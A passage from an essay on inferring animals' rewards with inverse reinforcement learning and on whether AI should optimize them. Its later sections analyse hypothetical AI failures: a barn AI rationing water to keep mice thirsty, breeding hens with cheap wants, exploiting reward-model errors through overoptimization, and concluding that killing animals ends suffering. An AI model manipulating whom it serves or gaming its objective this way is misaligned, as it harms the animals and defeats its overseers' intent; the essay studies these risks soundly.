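Their own method combines many two-way choices into a scale. With seven options, there are 21 pairs to test. Each option gets a "worth value" between 0 and 1, and the values add up to 1. This is close to the soft-optimal rule in another notation, since the logarithm of the ratio of two worth values corresponds to a difference in reward. The values depend on what else was on the list, so a drink may score high only because the animal liked the other options less.

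The method also measures how often choices are intransitive, like those of the gray jays, and how far individuals' preferences differ from the group's ranking. IRL studies could use both checks. The second would help because a single reward function fitted to ten mice can hide differences in what individual mice want.

When individual animals differ in what they choose, we also have to decide whether to accommodate the difference or treat it. Franks and colleagues found that some rats put much more effort than others into keeping their surroundings dark, which is safer for a rat. The rats that made less effort might not need darkness as much, or they might be coping badly. We can't tell which from their choices alone, and Kirkden and Pajor (2006), in *Using preference, motivation and aversion tests to ask scientific questions*, recommend combining preference tests with other measures of welfare.

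### The animals in the IRL recordings

Most of the animals whose rewards researchers have estimated with IRL were captive, and many had been trained or deprived of something. These circumstances limit which things researchers can rank by value from the animals' choices.

| Recordings | What was fixed beforehand | What the choices don't rank |
|---|---|---|
| Worms on a temperature gradient | Kept at 20°C, fed or starved | Temperatures for worms with another history |
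| Thirsty mice in the labyrinth | No water except at one port, one home cage | Water against company or better housing |
| Mice in an empty arena | Nothing to find or hide in | Anything except one movement against another |
| Macaques steering to a target | Trained to use a joystick for juice | Steering against some other activity |
| Black-tailed gulls | Breeding at a colony beside a city | Habitats out of range or already built over |

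The worms are the clearest case of training. Their "preference" peaks at 20°C because the experimenters kept them at that temperature, and the same kind of worm kept at another temperature would have shown a different one.

The labyrinth experiment shows how an observer can misjudge what animals value by being wrong about their choice set, the options available to them. The water port had only an ordinary reward for the mice that weren't thirsty because they couldn't drink there, and the researchers knew this. Someone with only the recordings and a map of the maze might assume that the port was working and conclude that mice don't care about water unless an experimenter has deprived them.

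The goal that researchers labeled "home" also needs careful interpretation. The mice could choose only between the maze and their cage, so a high inferred reward for the entrance means that they preferred the cage to the maze at certain moments. It doesn't show that mice like standard cages, just as the 1973 experiment doesn't show that hens like wire. Offering the mice a second home cage with more nesting material would reveal more about their housing preferences than recording thousands of extra turns in the maze.

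Recordings from an empty arena have the opposite problem. Every option is a movement, so the model has to attribute rearing, turning and grooming to rewards for those movements. A mouse that rears against a wall may be looking for a way out, but if the model has no state for being outside, it can only assign the reward to rearing itself. An AI that maximized this reward would have no reason to open the door and let the mouse out.

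The estimates can still accurately describe behavior in the experiment. To make them more useful for welfare, researchers could record which options were available at each step and restrict the sum in the soft Bellman equation to those. They could also test animals at several levels of deprivation and from several kinds of housing. If the estimated reward for a nest box stayed high across these conditions, it would be much more credible than an estimate from one group of thirsty mice.

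### Animals that live free

Wild animals' choices have limits too, so tracking them does not necessarily avoid these problems. Browning and Veit (2021), in *Freedom and Animal Welfare*, note that zoos can free animals from hunger and disease while restricting their choice of behavior. They call for more research comparing the welfare of captive and wild animals, because we can't just guess whether captivity or the wild is better for them.

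A hypothetical hare can feed in a meadow or under cover. The food is worth 3 in the meadow and 1 under cover, but foxes hunt in the meadow, and the danger reduces its overall value to 0. The hare therefore feeds under cover 73 percent of the time. An analyst whose map shows vegetation but not foxes would estimate that cover is worth 1 more than meadow. If an AI used that estimate to plan a fox-free reserve and filled it with cover, the hares would get the poorer food. Without foxes, the hare would feed in the meadow 88 percent of the time once it had learned that the meadow was safe.

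Hunger has the opposite effect, driving animals into places they would otherwise avoid. Human land use changes which options animals have. The Kabushima gulls' high inferred reward for a category that includes ports could reflect how they ranked the places left after people built a city next to the colony. While breeding, the gulls also had to keep returning to their nests, so a distant marsh was effectively unavailable to them.

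In the wild, researchers cannot lock or unlock a gate to test whether an option was open to an animal. Ecologists who study habitat selection compare the places an animal used with the places they assume it could have used, and the estimated preference changes with that assumption. Inverse reinforcement learning on a map has the same weakness, because it usually treats a move to any neighboring cell as possible, even if the cell contains another animal's territory.

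Researchers know what options an animal has in a captive experiment but can offer only a few, whereas recordings of wild animals cover many options that are poorly known. The two approaches can be combined by using a species' natural history to decide what to test, as Fraser and Matthews recommend, and the mink experiment did roughly this. Wild mink dive for prey and use several nest sites, which suggested offering a pool and a spare nest. But wild mink also patrol territories one to four kilometers long, and the only extra space in the experiment was a compartment about the size of a farm cage. The mink worked less hard to reach it than to reach the pool. EFSA observes that the compartment was small and empty, so this result is weak evidence of how hard a mink would work for room to roam.

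## Whether an AI should serve an animal's inferred reward

Even if researchers knew every option an animal had and estimated its reward without error, an AI developer would still have to decide whether increasing that reward would be good for the animal, and whether the AI should take the animal's good into account when making decisions.

Only a few writers have proposed that AI systems learn what animals want, and they rely on behavior to very different degrees.

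### Proposals for learning from animals

Ziesche (2021), in *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals*, comes closest to recommending inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ziesche mainly proposes giving AI systems raw data on animals, such as body temperature, signs of stress, and movements recorded by camera traps, satellites and implanted microchips. The AI would search these data for patterns related to wellbeing. Ziesche mentions IRL once, alongside deep reinforcement learning, as a technique that might find these patterns, but doesn't specify the states and actions or how the AI would choose among rewards that fit the data equally well.

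Ziesche wants the AI to have raw data because people eat animals, wear them and take over their habitats, and so have a motive to reach convenient conclusions about them. Ziesche also hopes that animals might one day report on their own welfare, and cites as an early attempt a 1995 experiment in which Carey and Fry trained pigs to press one lever when a drug made them anxious. The pigs also pressed that lever when other things made them anxious.

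Sarma and Hay, by contrast, want AI to learn human values. They would start from seven shared emotional systems that the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp identified in mammals: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play. In a footnote, they imagine running IRL on videos of humans and, separately, of other mammals, then comparing the inferred goals. This would use animal behavior directly, but to test an idea about people. Their example of a badly designed AI is a household robot that serves the family pet for dinner. They describe its mistake as overlooking the owners' attachment to the pet, and they don't discuss what the pet would want.

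Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, criticizes the idea that an AI can just learn its ethics from society. The designers first have to decide whose values count (standing), how to identify those values (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). They can't leave these decisions to the AI, because it needs the answers before it can start learning. Animals such as cows and frogs can't answer survey questions. Designers could observe their behavior or scan their brains instead, but Baum warns that they would have to make "sweeping assumptions" to interpret the results.

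Baum also considers farm robots, which already manage livestock in some places. If the robots learned values only from people, they could continue or worsen the mistreatment of livestock. If they learned from the livestock too, they might find ways to treat the animals better without reducing production, or conclude that the animals should go free.

The most ambitious proposal relies least on observed behavior. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, under which a superintelligent AI would do what humans would agree they wanted if they knew more and had longer to think. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret (2023) proposes extending this to all sentient beings. The AI would build a detailed model of each mind, work out how its preferences would change with more knowledge and reflection, and act on the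 preferences that cohere. Records of behavior might help build the models, but the AI would follow the extrapolated preferences even where they differed from the animal's choices.

Moret doesn't conclude that developers should necessarily attempt this. A backlash from opponents might leave animals worse off, and an error could make the AI pursue the exact opposite of what sentient beings want. An AI would make this kind of error if it mistook an ordinary hen for the reversed hen, who picks what she hates. In *AI Alignment: The Case for Including Animals*, Moret and Ziesche later joined Peter Singer and Fai Tse in arguing, more modestly, that we should prevent harm to animals when doing so has no significant downsides.

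### Revealed preferences, informed preferences and interests

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things that an AI could follow. Animals can't readily supply the first two, instructions and expressed intentions. The other four are:

- revealed preferences, or what someone's behavior shows they prefer
- informed preferences, or what they would want if they were rational and informed
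- interests, or what is objectively best for them
- values, or what the AI morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it.

An inferred reward is normally an estimate of revealed preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) classifies IRL this way, and suggests that methods that try to remove cognitive biases could count as attempts to recover informed preferences. Inverse rational control could be adapted for this purpose because it estimates rewards and beliefs separately. An analyst could keep the estimated rewards, replace any mistaken beliefs with the true dynamics, and calculate what a well-informed animal would do.

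*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough to align AI with people's values. Gabriel gives three reasons. People sometimes want things that harm them, they have preferences about how others should live, and they may come to expect little because they have had little. The first reason clearly applies to animals. The second has a rough parallel in predators, since an AI that served a wolf's inferred reward would help it catch deer. The evidence that the third applies to animals is mixed, as the mink and the battery hens showed.

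Ziesche matches Gabriel's categories to the methods of animal welfare science, using behavior to identify preferences and physiology to identify interests. The second match is too simple, because even a perfect physiological measure would not establish which bodily states are good for an animal. Measurement also cannot establish that an animal's interests ought to count, which Gabriel treats as a separate moral question.

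### A dog that wants chocolate

A dog may love chocolate, which is poisonous to dogs. Suppose it chooses chocolate over a biscuit in 95 of 100 trials, with pieces too small to make it ill. The one-step formula makes the chocolate worth 2.9 more than the biscuit. Now someone offers the dog a larger piece with a 50 percent chance of making it ill. For simplicity, we assume that the larger piece is no more rewarding than a small one, and that being ill is worth −10 to the dog.

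The risk of illness lowers the chocolate's expected reward by 5, so the biscuit is now the better option by 2.1. A dog that understood this and gave the illness its full weight would choose the chocolate 11 percent of the time. But suppose the illness begins four hours later and the dog discounts the future by 1 percent a minute. The illness then counts for 9 percent of its full weight and lowers the expected reward by 0.45, so even a fully informed dog would choose the chocolate 92 percent of the time.

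Correcting the dog's beliefs therefore doesn't protect it. The AI would also have to replace the dog's discount factor with one that gives more weight to its future, and the dog's choices don't show that the AI should do so. Gabriel similarly notes that people's informed preferences can still be self-destructive.

Ziesche accepts that an AI would sometimes have to overrule an animal, such as when it eats unhealthy food or licks and scratches its wounds. Most dog owners would agree that a dog shouldn't be allowed to eat chocolate. But if an AI can dismiss any choice as short-sighted, its observations of the animal no longer constrain it. A keeper could use the same argument to keep a hen in a cage she wants to leave. It seems reasonable to require evidence, from someone who doesn't benefit from overruling the animal, that its choice would harm it later.

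### How theories of welfare treat an inferred reward

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well, and an inferred reward fits best with the theory that welfare consists in getting what one wants. On a simple version of that theory, eating chocolate is good in one respect for a dog that wants it, and the resulting illness is bad because the dog will want it to stop. But inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can attribute wants that an animal doesn't have. If a mouse freezes whenever a shadow passes overhead, the software will assign a reward to freezing, even if the response is a reflex.

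Hedonists think welfare is pleasure minus suffering, so they would weigh the few minutes of enjoyment the dog gets from the chocolate against the hours of misery that follow. On this view, the inferred reward matters only as evidence of how the dog feels, and it is imperfect evidence because animals can want things without liking them.

Delon's *Agential value*, the outline of a 2023 conference talk, argues that some things are good for a subject because they promote its aims or involve activities such as planning, exploring and playing. An inferred reward may capture an animal's aims but miss the value of pursuing them. In the most plausible model of the animal with the nest and the feeder, each trip lowers its reward by 0.69. An AI maximizing this reward would put the feeder beside the nest and count a gain of 69 for every 100 trips saved. On Delon's view, the animal might lose something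 by having less to do, even if it did find the trips a nuisance, as the model implies.

Other theories list things that are good for an individual whether or not it wants them. Gabriel's examples for people include health, nutrition, shelter, autonomy and social relationships. Ziesche cites a comparable scheme for animals by Mellor and Reid, which covers hunger and thirst, the physical environment, disease and injury, restrictions on behavior, and fear and pain. Such a list easily rules out the chocolate. It can also include interests that an animal has no way to pursue, such as vaccination. However, the people who write the list can get it wrong, so animals' choices are still a useful check, as they were for cage floors.

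All four theories would normally support giving water to a thirsty mouse. They are more likely to conflict when a choice harms the animal later, when the animal doesn't enjoy what it pursues, or when getting the reward leaves it with nothing to do. An AI could therefore use inferred rewards as evidence of an animal's interests without making them its goal. The evidence is strongest when the animal has tried every option and feels the consequences quickly.

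### Rewards for worms and thermostats

IRL will return a reward function for almost anything that behaves regularly. Suppose that in 100 checks of a room below 20°C, a thermostat switches the heater on 99 times and fails once because of a loose wire. The one-step formula makes "on" worth 4.6 more than "off", more than twice the estimate for the hen's perch. The thermostat presumably doesn't care about the temperature, so we can't tell from the size of an inferred reward whether anything matters to the system. The estimates for worms that seek 20°C have the same limitation.

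The usual reply is that we have to settle sentience separately. Moret would include every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, because a chance of harm is worse than no harm. Moret sees strong evidence that vertebrates and many invertebrates are sentient. This would include the hens, mice and monkeys, but it leaves the worm's case unclear. Moret doesn't give a number for "non-negligible". Baum is more cautious about some animals and calls the research on fish inconclusive.

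Delon rejects the assumption that only sentient beings have welfare. One motivation is a thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers about beings that are conscious and make plans but feel no pleasure or pain. Chalmers thinks it would still be wrong to kill or imprison them. If he is right, evidence that an animal has goals could matter even if we were unsure about its feelings. But IRL alone can't provide that evidence, because it assumes that whatever it observes is pursuing a reward. Researchers would need to look for abilities that a thermostat lacks, such as planning and exploring.

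The thermostat example is therefore a good reason not to use IRL to decide which beings count morally, but a much weaker objection to using it for animals we already have other reasons to think are sentient.

Some people would exclude even clearly sentient animals. Yudkowsky argues that including animals directly would be unfair to people who don't want this, since an AI built from human values would already reflect how much humans care about animals. Moret replies that we wouldn't accept an AI that extrapolated only men's wishes and left women to depend on how much men cared about them. The comparison is persuasive about the risk of being left out, but it assumes that animals have a claim to be included similar to women's.

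### Choices an animal never makes

Gabriel points out that revealed preferences are reliable evidence only about choices that people actually face, which may not include emergencies. Animals face far fewer of the choices that an AI might make for them. During a bird flu outbreak, an AI running a farm might have to decide whether to keep hens indoors for three months or let them out at some risk of infection. Hens have never made that choice, and they don't choose how breeders will change their descendants.

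An analyst could estimate the value of outdoor access and the harm of illness separately. Hens can show how much they want to go outside, and veterinary data can supply the chance of infection. The AI would then subtract the expected harm from illness from the value of the outdoor run. This assumes that the two can simply be added together. It also requires an estimate of how bad the illness is for a hen, which she has few ways to express, and a decision about how much her future should count. Experimenters could at least check the method on smaller trade-offs that hens can experience, such as a longer walk through rain to reach better grass.

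Moret proposes extrapolating what the animal would want if it could understand the choice. This might give a squirrel "weird preferences", and Moret admits that we have no idea what they would look like. As Moret points out, humans can't work out their own extrapolated preferences either, but a person can look at the AI's conclusion and object to it. Because a squirrel can't, a mistake in the AI's model of the squirrel would be much harder to catch.

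### Who chooses the model

Ziesche hopes that raw data will keep human self-interest out of the AI's conclusions. But people still choose the states, the discount factor and the rule for selecting one reward from the many that fit the data, and self-interest can influence those choices. A farmer who wanted to save space, for example, would have a reason to set the reward for staying put to zero, the convention that favored locking the animal in its nest.

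The way people measure a preference can also determine the result. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that asked how she thought she should drive would save energy. Animals can't tell us how they think they should act, but two ways of observing them can still conflict, as they did when researchers measured how long mink spent in water and how hard they worked to reach it.

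These examples show that an AI can't get a neutral answer just by watching animals. Raw data still have an important advantage over a farmer's assurance that the hens are comfortable, because other people can reanalyze the data using different assumptions. A result that holds under several reasonable models is harder to dismiss as the choice of an interested party. But outsiders can check this only if they can see the data and the model, which a farm may have little incentive to publish. They would also need to know what the farm chose not to record.

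### Training language models on written principles

The main alternative in 2025 and 2026 is to train language models on text about how to treat animals, rather than to observe the animals themselves. Anima International's *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* describes two versions. In the first, developers teach a model a general principle and rely on it to work out what the principle requires. Anima International compares this to the written constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. In the second, developers train the model on many specific cases and hope that it infers a good principle from them. For example, a purchasing agent should buy higher-welfare eggs, even at a reasonable extra cost.

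Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested how well text of this kind works on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. They trained one copy on about 3,000 synthetic documents resembling institutional reports. The documents linked concern for animals with good outcomes and claimed that helpful, honest and harmless AI systems naturally develop empathy for nonhumans. They trained another copy on questions about animals with compassionate answers. Both copies then took a 26-question test, and another AI model graded their answers on criteria such as considering the animals' interests, suggesting less harmful options and acknowledging uncertainty.

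The copy trained on documents scored 77 percent and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40 percent. Brazilek and Tidmarsh then gave both copies ordinary training unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples, the scores were 48 and 42 percent. After 5,000, they were 52.2 and 51.7 percent, so the advantage of training on documents had disappeared.

The first comparison is somewhat unfair as a test of training on questions and answers, because the copy trained that way learned from only 0.19 million relevant tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 5.12 million for the other copy. Oddly, the question-and-answer copy's score also rose from 40 to almost 52 percent during training that had nothing to do with animals. The test probably measures general skill at answering questions as well as concern for animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also haven't yet checked whether the AI grader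 agrees with human experts.

Written principles can cover matters that IRL can't, such as which animals count and what to do when sentience is uncertain. They can also apply to a species that nobody has studied. But a model trained to give weight to hens' welfare may still lack information about what hens prefer. The purchasing agent needs that information to identify the higher-welfare eggs. If one supplier offers perches 40 cm high and another offers perches 100 cm high, experiments on hens are more useful for choosing between them than more written guidance about compassion.

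Adding reports of those experiments to the training text may not be enough. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) compares matched passages about animal welfare that differ in one linguistic feature at a time. Training the very small model Llama-3.2-1B on text that asserted a position moved its reasoning toward that position, whereas text that described a scene did not. Concrete sensory description and hedged language made the model's reasoning less favorable to animals. An honest report of a preference test is mostly description and hedging. If larger models respond the same way, developers may be tempted to train them on confident claims that go beyond the evidence. It might be better to teach the principle in training and let the model look up the experiments when making a decision.

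Behavioral evidence could also help with some of the questions that Anima International considers unresolved. One is how many hours of mild pain are as bad as a minute of extreme pain. Animals' choices between a longer, milder discomfort and a shorter, stronger one might give a rough answer for low intensities, although nobody should run the experiment with extreme pain. Another unresolved question is whether hens in battery cages have lives worth living. The post puts the chance at 10 percent, and an inferred reward can't improve on that guess because it has no zero point. It also can't settle how much a pig matters compared with a shrimp, which is part of the problem of combining different animals' rewards.

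Anima International also reports on a team that tested current models. When asked directly, most models described animal welfare as important. They varied more in whether they identified an animal's interests in a request that didn't mention them, and most of all in whether they defended those interests when the user pushed back or something else was at stake. More data on animals is unlikely to fix a model's tendency to give in to the user, but it could improve the test. Researchers could ask models to predict the results of preference experiments that weren't in their training data, such as which of two floors a group of hens will choose, and then compare the predictions with the hens' choices.

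## Turning inferred rewards into an objective an AI can optimize

Suppose a developer accepts the estimates and wants an AI to run a barn or a nature reserve to maximize the animals' inferred rewards. The AI needs a single objective, so the developer has to put different animals' rewards on one scale and decide what happens when the animals want incompatible things. The AI will then search for ways to raise the total, including some that nobody thought of when recording the animals.

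### Two hens and one place on the perch

One hen chooses the perch over the floor on 88 nights in 100, and another chooses it on 73. From these rates, the soft-optimal formula gives the perch a reward about 2.0 higher than the floor for the first hen and about 1.0 higher for the second. If the perch has room for only one of them, an AI that adds up inferred rewards will give it to the first hen, because it treats her as wanting it twice as much.

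But the second hen may want the perch just as much and choose less consistently, since we can infer only the product of desire and consistency from choices. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analyzed data from 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true differences were known. Consistency, measured by the number that converts a difference into log-odds, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across people. If hens vary as much, one hen could get six times the weight of another who wants the perch equally.

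The extra weight may even go to the hen who would benefit less from help. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) shows that when people choose between two options, those who misjudge them by larger amounts end up worse off on average. If both hens want the perch equally and sleep on the floor only by mistake, the second hen misses 27 nights on the perch and the first misses 12. Better lighting that helped them find the perch could therefore benefit the second hen more than twice as much, yet the sum gives her half as much weight as the first.

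A hen can also choose more consistently in some comparisons than in others. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) notes that a difficult comparison pushes choices toward 50–50, which hides how much the options differ in value. In an example adapted from Xing, a hen chooses between a perch, a straw bale and the floor, two at a time. She picks the perch over the bale 60 times in 100, the perch over the floor 60 times, and the bale over the floor 88 times. She prefers the perch to both alternatives, but the standard model ranks the bale first because she chose it over the floor so often.

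A shared unit would help compare the hens. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) defines utilities as comparable only when they are expressed in the same unit. For hens, the unit could be a handful of mealworms. Suppose the first hen chooses mealworms over nothing in 88 trials out of 100 and the second in 73, and each chose the perch just as often. Each hen then values the perch at one handful of mealworms, so the two count equally. Differences in how consistently the hens choose cancel out, provided each hen is equally consistent in both tests. But this assumes that a handful is worth the same to both hens. If one is hungrier, she will value mealworms more and appear to care less about perches.

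How long a hen takes to choose might also help. In Xing's data, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A hen who hesitates may find the options close in value, while one who chooses quickly but erratically may not be paying attention. Researchers would need to test this on hens, since an old or lame hen may be slow for other reasons.

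### Rescaling each animal to a common range

Another approach is to rescale each animal's rewards to the same range. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* describes a version that sets the best option to 1 and the worst to 0. Both hens then get 1 for the perch and 0 for the floor, which seems fair. But a third hen who takes the perch on 51 nights in 100 also gets 1 and 0, although her inferred difference is only 0.04 and she may hardly care where she sleeps.

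The result also depends on which options are listed. Suppose we add a dust bath, which is worth 4 to the first hen and 1 to the second. The perch is now worth 0.5 to the first hen and still 1 to the second, so the second hen gets the place on the perch. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports a general limit. If a method never recommends an outcome when another would be better for everyone, and it counts more than one individual, then irrelevant options can affect its result and individuals can gain by lying. Hens won't misreport what they want, but a farmer could change the result by leaving the dust bath off the list.

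*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for equalizing the variance instead of the range, because this most plausibly gives everyone an equal say. The two methods agree when there are two options. With four options, equalizing the variance gives a hen who likes only one of them a gap of 2.3 between good and bad, and a hen who likes two of them equally a gap of 2.0, so the first hen has slightly more influence. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that an earlier search for the right way to rescale individuals found no method that was clearly best.

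Scaling every animal's rewards to a common range assumes that the difference between the best and worst options matters equally to each animal. This is uncertain even for people. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) notes that on a scale from 0 to 100, one person may use only 0 to 10 and another only 90 to 100, so giving them the same scale doesn't make their ratings comparable. Browning (2023), in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, finds a similar problem in measures of animal welfare. If two animals give different readings, their experiences may differ, or the same experience may produce different readings in each. Assuming that similar animals have similar experiences is reasonable for two hens of the same strain, but less so for a hen and a fish.

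Using a common range across species assumes that a hen's life can go as well or as badly as a person's. Višak (2022) defends a similar view, that species have the same capacity for welfare despite their different cognitive abilities. But Rethink Priorities says in *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species* that, on many plausible theories, differences between species affect how much welfare an animal is capable of. Inferred rewards can't settle the disagreement, because their original sizes weren't comparable across species, and rescaling discards them anyway. A handful of soil can contain thousands of roundworms, so an AI that gave each one the same range as a hen would spend most of its effort on roundworms.

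### A wolf, a deer and three plans

Even when their rewards are measured on a common scale, animals may want incompatible things. Ziesche's *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals* gives predators and prey as an example but leaves open how an AI should combine their interests.

Suppose an AI manages a reserve with one wolf and one deer and has three plans to choose from. It could leave the reserve open, fence off a refuge for the deer, or separate the animals completely and feed the wolf carcasses. The table gives hypothetical rewards for each plan and its score under three rules.

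| Plan | Wolf | Deer | Sum | Product | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open reserve | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Partial refuge | 7 | 3 | 10 | 21 | 3 |
| Full separation | 4 | 5 | 9 | 20 | 4 |

The open reserve has the highest total reward, while full separation gives the worse-off animal the most. The partial refuge has the highest product, which is the score used in Nash bargaining. That score multiplies each side's gain over what it would get without an agreement, assumed here to be 0 for both. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, another bargaining rule, is meant to give each side the same share of its best possible gain. It also selects the partial refuge, where the wolf gets 70 percent of its maximum and the deer gets 60 percent.

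Suppose the deer's rewards should all be twice as large, an error that could easily come from misjudging how consistently it chooses. Summing the rewards now leads to full separation, and protecting the worst-off leads to the partial refuge. Bargaining still leads to the partial refuge, because doubling one side's gains doubles every plan's product and leaves their ranking unchanged. This is an advantage when the scale is unknown, but the result depends on what happens without an agreement. If the reserve would otherwise stay open, the wolf loses under both other plans, so bargaining keeps the reserve open.

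Protecting the worst-off animal also requires a common zero point, which behavior doesn't provide. Adding 2 to each of the deer's rewards changes none of its choices but makes the partial refuge the best plan for the worst-off animal.

Moret responds to the worry that an AI would serve predators by arguing that the prey's desire to avoid intense suffering would outweigh the predators' desire to hunt. This is plausible, but the argument requires comparing the strength of different animals' desires, and inferred rewards don't allow that. If a wolf always chases and a deer always flees, the formula gives both an infinite difference in reward.

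The missing zero point also affects how many animals an AI would try to produce. If every animal's reward is slightly positive at each step, the AI can raise the total by breeding as many as possible. Subtracting a large enough constant makes every reward negative without affecting the animals' choices, and the AI can then raise the total by having no animals. Ziesche warns that an AI might conclude that painlessly killing all animals would end their suffering, and suggests giving weight to self-preservation. The developer would have to choose that weight, because it can't be inferred from ordinary movement.

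### Why maximizing makes errors worse

The evidence for an inferred reward is strongest in conditions the animal has experienced. Suppose researchers test hens on perches between 40 and 100 cm high and find that the inferred reward rises by 0.02 per centimeter. An AI that extrapolated this trend would put the perches near the roof of the barn, where hens could injure themselves jumping down. Even a reward that fits existing behavior perfectly can fail when the environment's dynamics change.

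Searching through many options adds another error. Suppose an AI compares 100 untried pen designs that are all equally good, and each estimated reward is off by a random, normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1. If the AI picks the design with the highest estimate, it picks the one whose reward it overestimates most, by about 2.5 on average. With 1,000 designs, the average overestimate rises to about 3.2, but the chosen pen is no better.

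Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed a similar effect with language models in 2022. They treated one reward model as the true reward and trained others to imitate it. As they optimized harder against an imitation, the true reward first rose and then fell. Similarly, an AI running a barn could make changes that help the hens at first, then start making changes that exploit errors in its estimate of what they value.

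### Keeping mice thirsty

The AI can also change what the animals want. Ashwood and colleagues modeled a mouse's reward for water as a fixed map multiplied by a weight that varies over time. Suppose an AI controls the water port and each drink earns the current weight, which is 1 for a mouse with free access to water and 3 for a thirsty one. With free access, the mouse takes 20 drinks a day, for a total reward of 20. If the AI rations it to 10 drinks a day, each earns 3, for a total of 30. An AI that maximizes total reward, using the weight at the time of each drink, will therefore ration the water.

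But free access scores higher than rationing at either weight, by 20 to 10 at a weight of 1 and by 60 to 30 at a weight of 3. Rationing wins only because the AI compares a thirsty mouse's rewards with those of a mouse that has had enough.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* proves a general version of this for an AI that can permanently switch someone from one reward function to another. If the highest average reward the person could get is greater after the switch than without it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will make the switch. Thirst isn't permanent, but the AI can maintain it. Suppose making the mouse thirsty takes one day without water. An AI that plans for one or two days will provide free access to water, because the reward lost on the first day exceeds any gain from rationing. Over three days the two options give equal total reward, and an AI that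 plans for four or more days will deprive the mouse.

Having the AI plan less far ahead doesn't solve the problem. The same paper gives the example of clickbait, which a system optimizing only for the next click would favor even though it erodes users' trust. A farm AI that planned only one day ahead might similarly choose a feed that hens love but that makes them ill a week later.

The case for keeping the mouse thirsty also depends on an arbitrary constant. Ashwood and colleagues can recover the rewards at each time step only up to an added constant. Suppose a day has 100 steps and the mouse takes at most one drink per step. If we subtract the current weight from every reward, drinking scores 0 and doing anything else scores −1 or −3. The mouse's choices in their model stay the same, but free access now totals −80 and rationing −270, so the AI provides plenty of water. Recordings of movement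 alone can't show whether thirst is an opportunity for reward or a deficit.

Researchers could help settle this by letting mice live for a few days in a compartment with free water and a few days in one with rationed water, and then letting them choose where to live. We would expect them to choose free water, but the maze recordings don't contain that preference, and an AI needs it in its objective.

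### Breeding and training animals with cheap wants

An AI could also replace the animals with ones easier to please. Moret considers an AI that tries to satisfy all the beings that will exist after it acts, and warns that it could create huge numbers of digital minds with simple wishes. The equivalent in a barn would be breeding hens that want only feed. Rescaling to a common range would make this more attractive, because a hen that wants only feed and gets it would score 1, the same as a hen with feed, a perch and an outdoor run.

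Paul Thompson's blind chicken problem is a milder version of this. Hens born blind seem to cope better with crowding, and the question is whether to farm them for that reason. An inferred reward can't show what is wrong with breeding such hens, because it measures only how well a life matches the wants the animal has.

Moret's solution is for the AI to serve only the beings that exist at each moment and to include new ones once they exist. Existing beings would then decide which new minds to create. This works for Moret because the AI consults idealized versions of those beings, which understand the consequences. A hen's inferred reward doesn't include preferences about her descendants, so it can't guide that decision. The solution also doesn't stop an AI from changing animals that already exist.

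Training an animal can raise the score without changing what the animal wants or gets. Suppose the AI teaches the second hen to choose more predictably, so that she takes the perch on 88 of every 100 nights when both places are free. Her inferred difference doubles from 1.0 to 2.0, so each night on the perch counts twice as much. Ashwood and colleagues' model of the thirsty mice has the same ambiguity. It has no separate parameter for consistency, so a higher weight on water could mean that a mouse is thirstier or that it chooses more consistently.

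### Keeping several possible rewards

One remedy is for the AI to keep a range of rewards that fit the behavior, instead of picking one. Averaging them isn't enough, as the animal with the nest and the feeder shows. Across the four rewards that fitted its behavior, the average value of being at the nest is about 6 with the door open and 35 with it blocked, so an AI that maximized the average would lock the animal in. A cautious AI that avoided any change that made things worse under even one of the rewards would leave the door open, because blocking it makes things worse under the reward with a fixed penalty for moving.

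That caution can easily stop the AI from acting at all. When an action's effects change, the rewards that Skalse and colleagues allow can give it almost any value, so almost anything new will score badly under some reward. The AI needs biological limits on which rewards to consider, such as a plausible penalty for walking to the feeder.

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this kind of caution on a simulated robot. Its designers had written a reward for a world of grass and dirt, without considering lava. The robot treated that reward as evidence about what they wanted, considered several possibilities and planned cautiously, so it avoided lava. The test didn't involve animals, whose behavior may be consistent with many more possibilities.

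Collecting more data narrows the range, but slowly when choices are erratic. Xing derives a lower bound on the number of choices needed just to tell which of two options is better. If a hen picks the better option 52.5 percent of the time, the analyst needs at least 324 choices to keep the risk of error to 5 percent or less. A hen may also choose two pens equally often because she can't detect an important difference between them, such as the risk of disease, and observing more of her choices won't reveal it.

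### Letting the animals keep choosing

An AI could instead leave some decisions to the animals. In an *assistance game*, the AI tries to maximize another player's reward without knowing what that reward is, so it has a reason to watch what the player does and adjust. In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant this way to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, and people needed fewer actions to finish with its help.

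Milking robots on dairy farms resemble an assistance game, but they don't infer the cow's reward. Cows enter when they choose, and the robot milks them if enough time has passed since their last milking. The robot usually offers feed, so a visit doesn't show that the cow wants to be milked. An assistance game for cows would have to vary the feed and the waiting time to infer why a cow enters.

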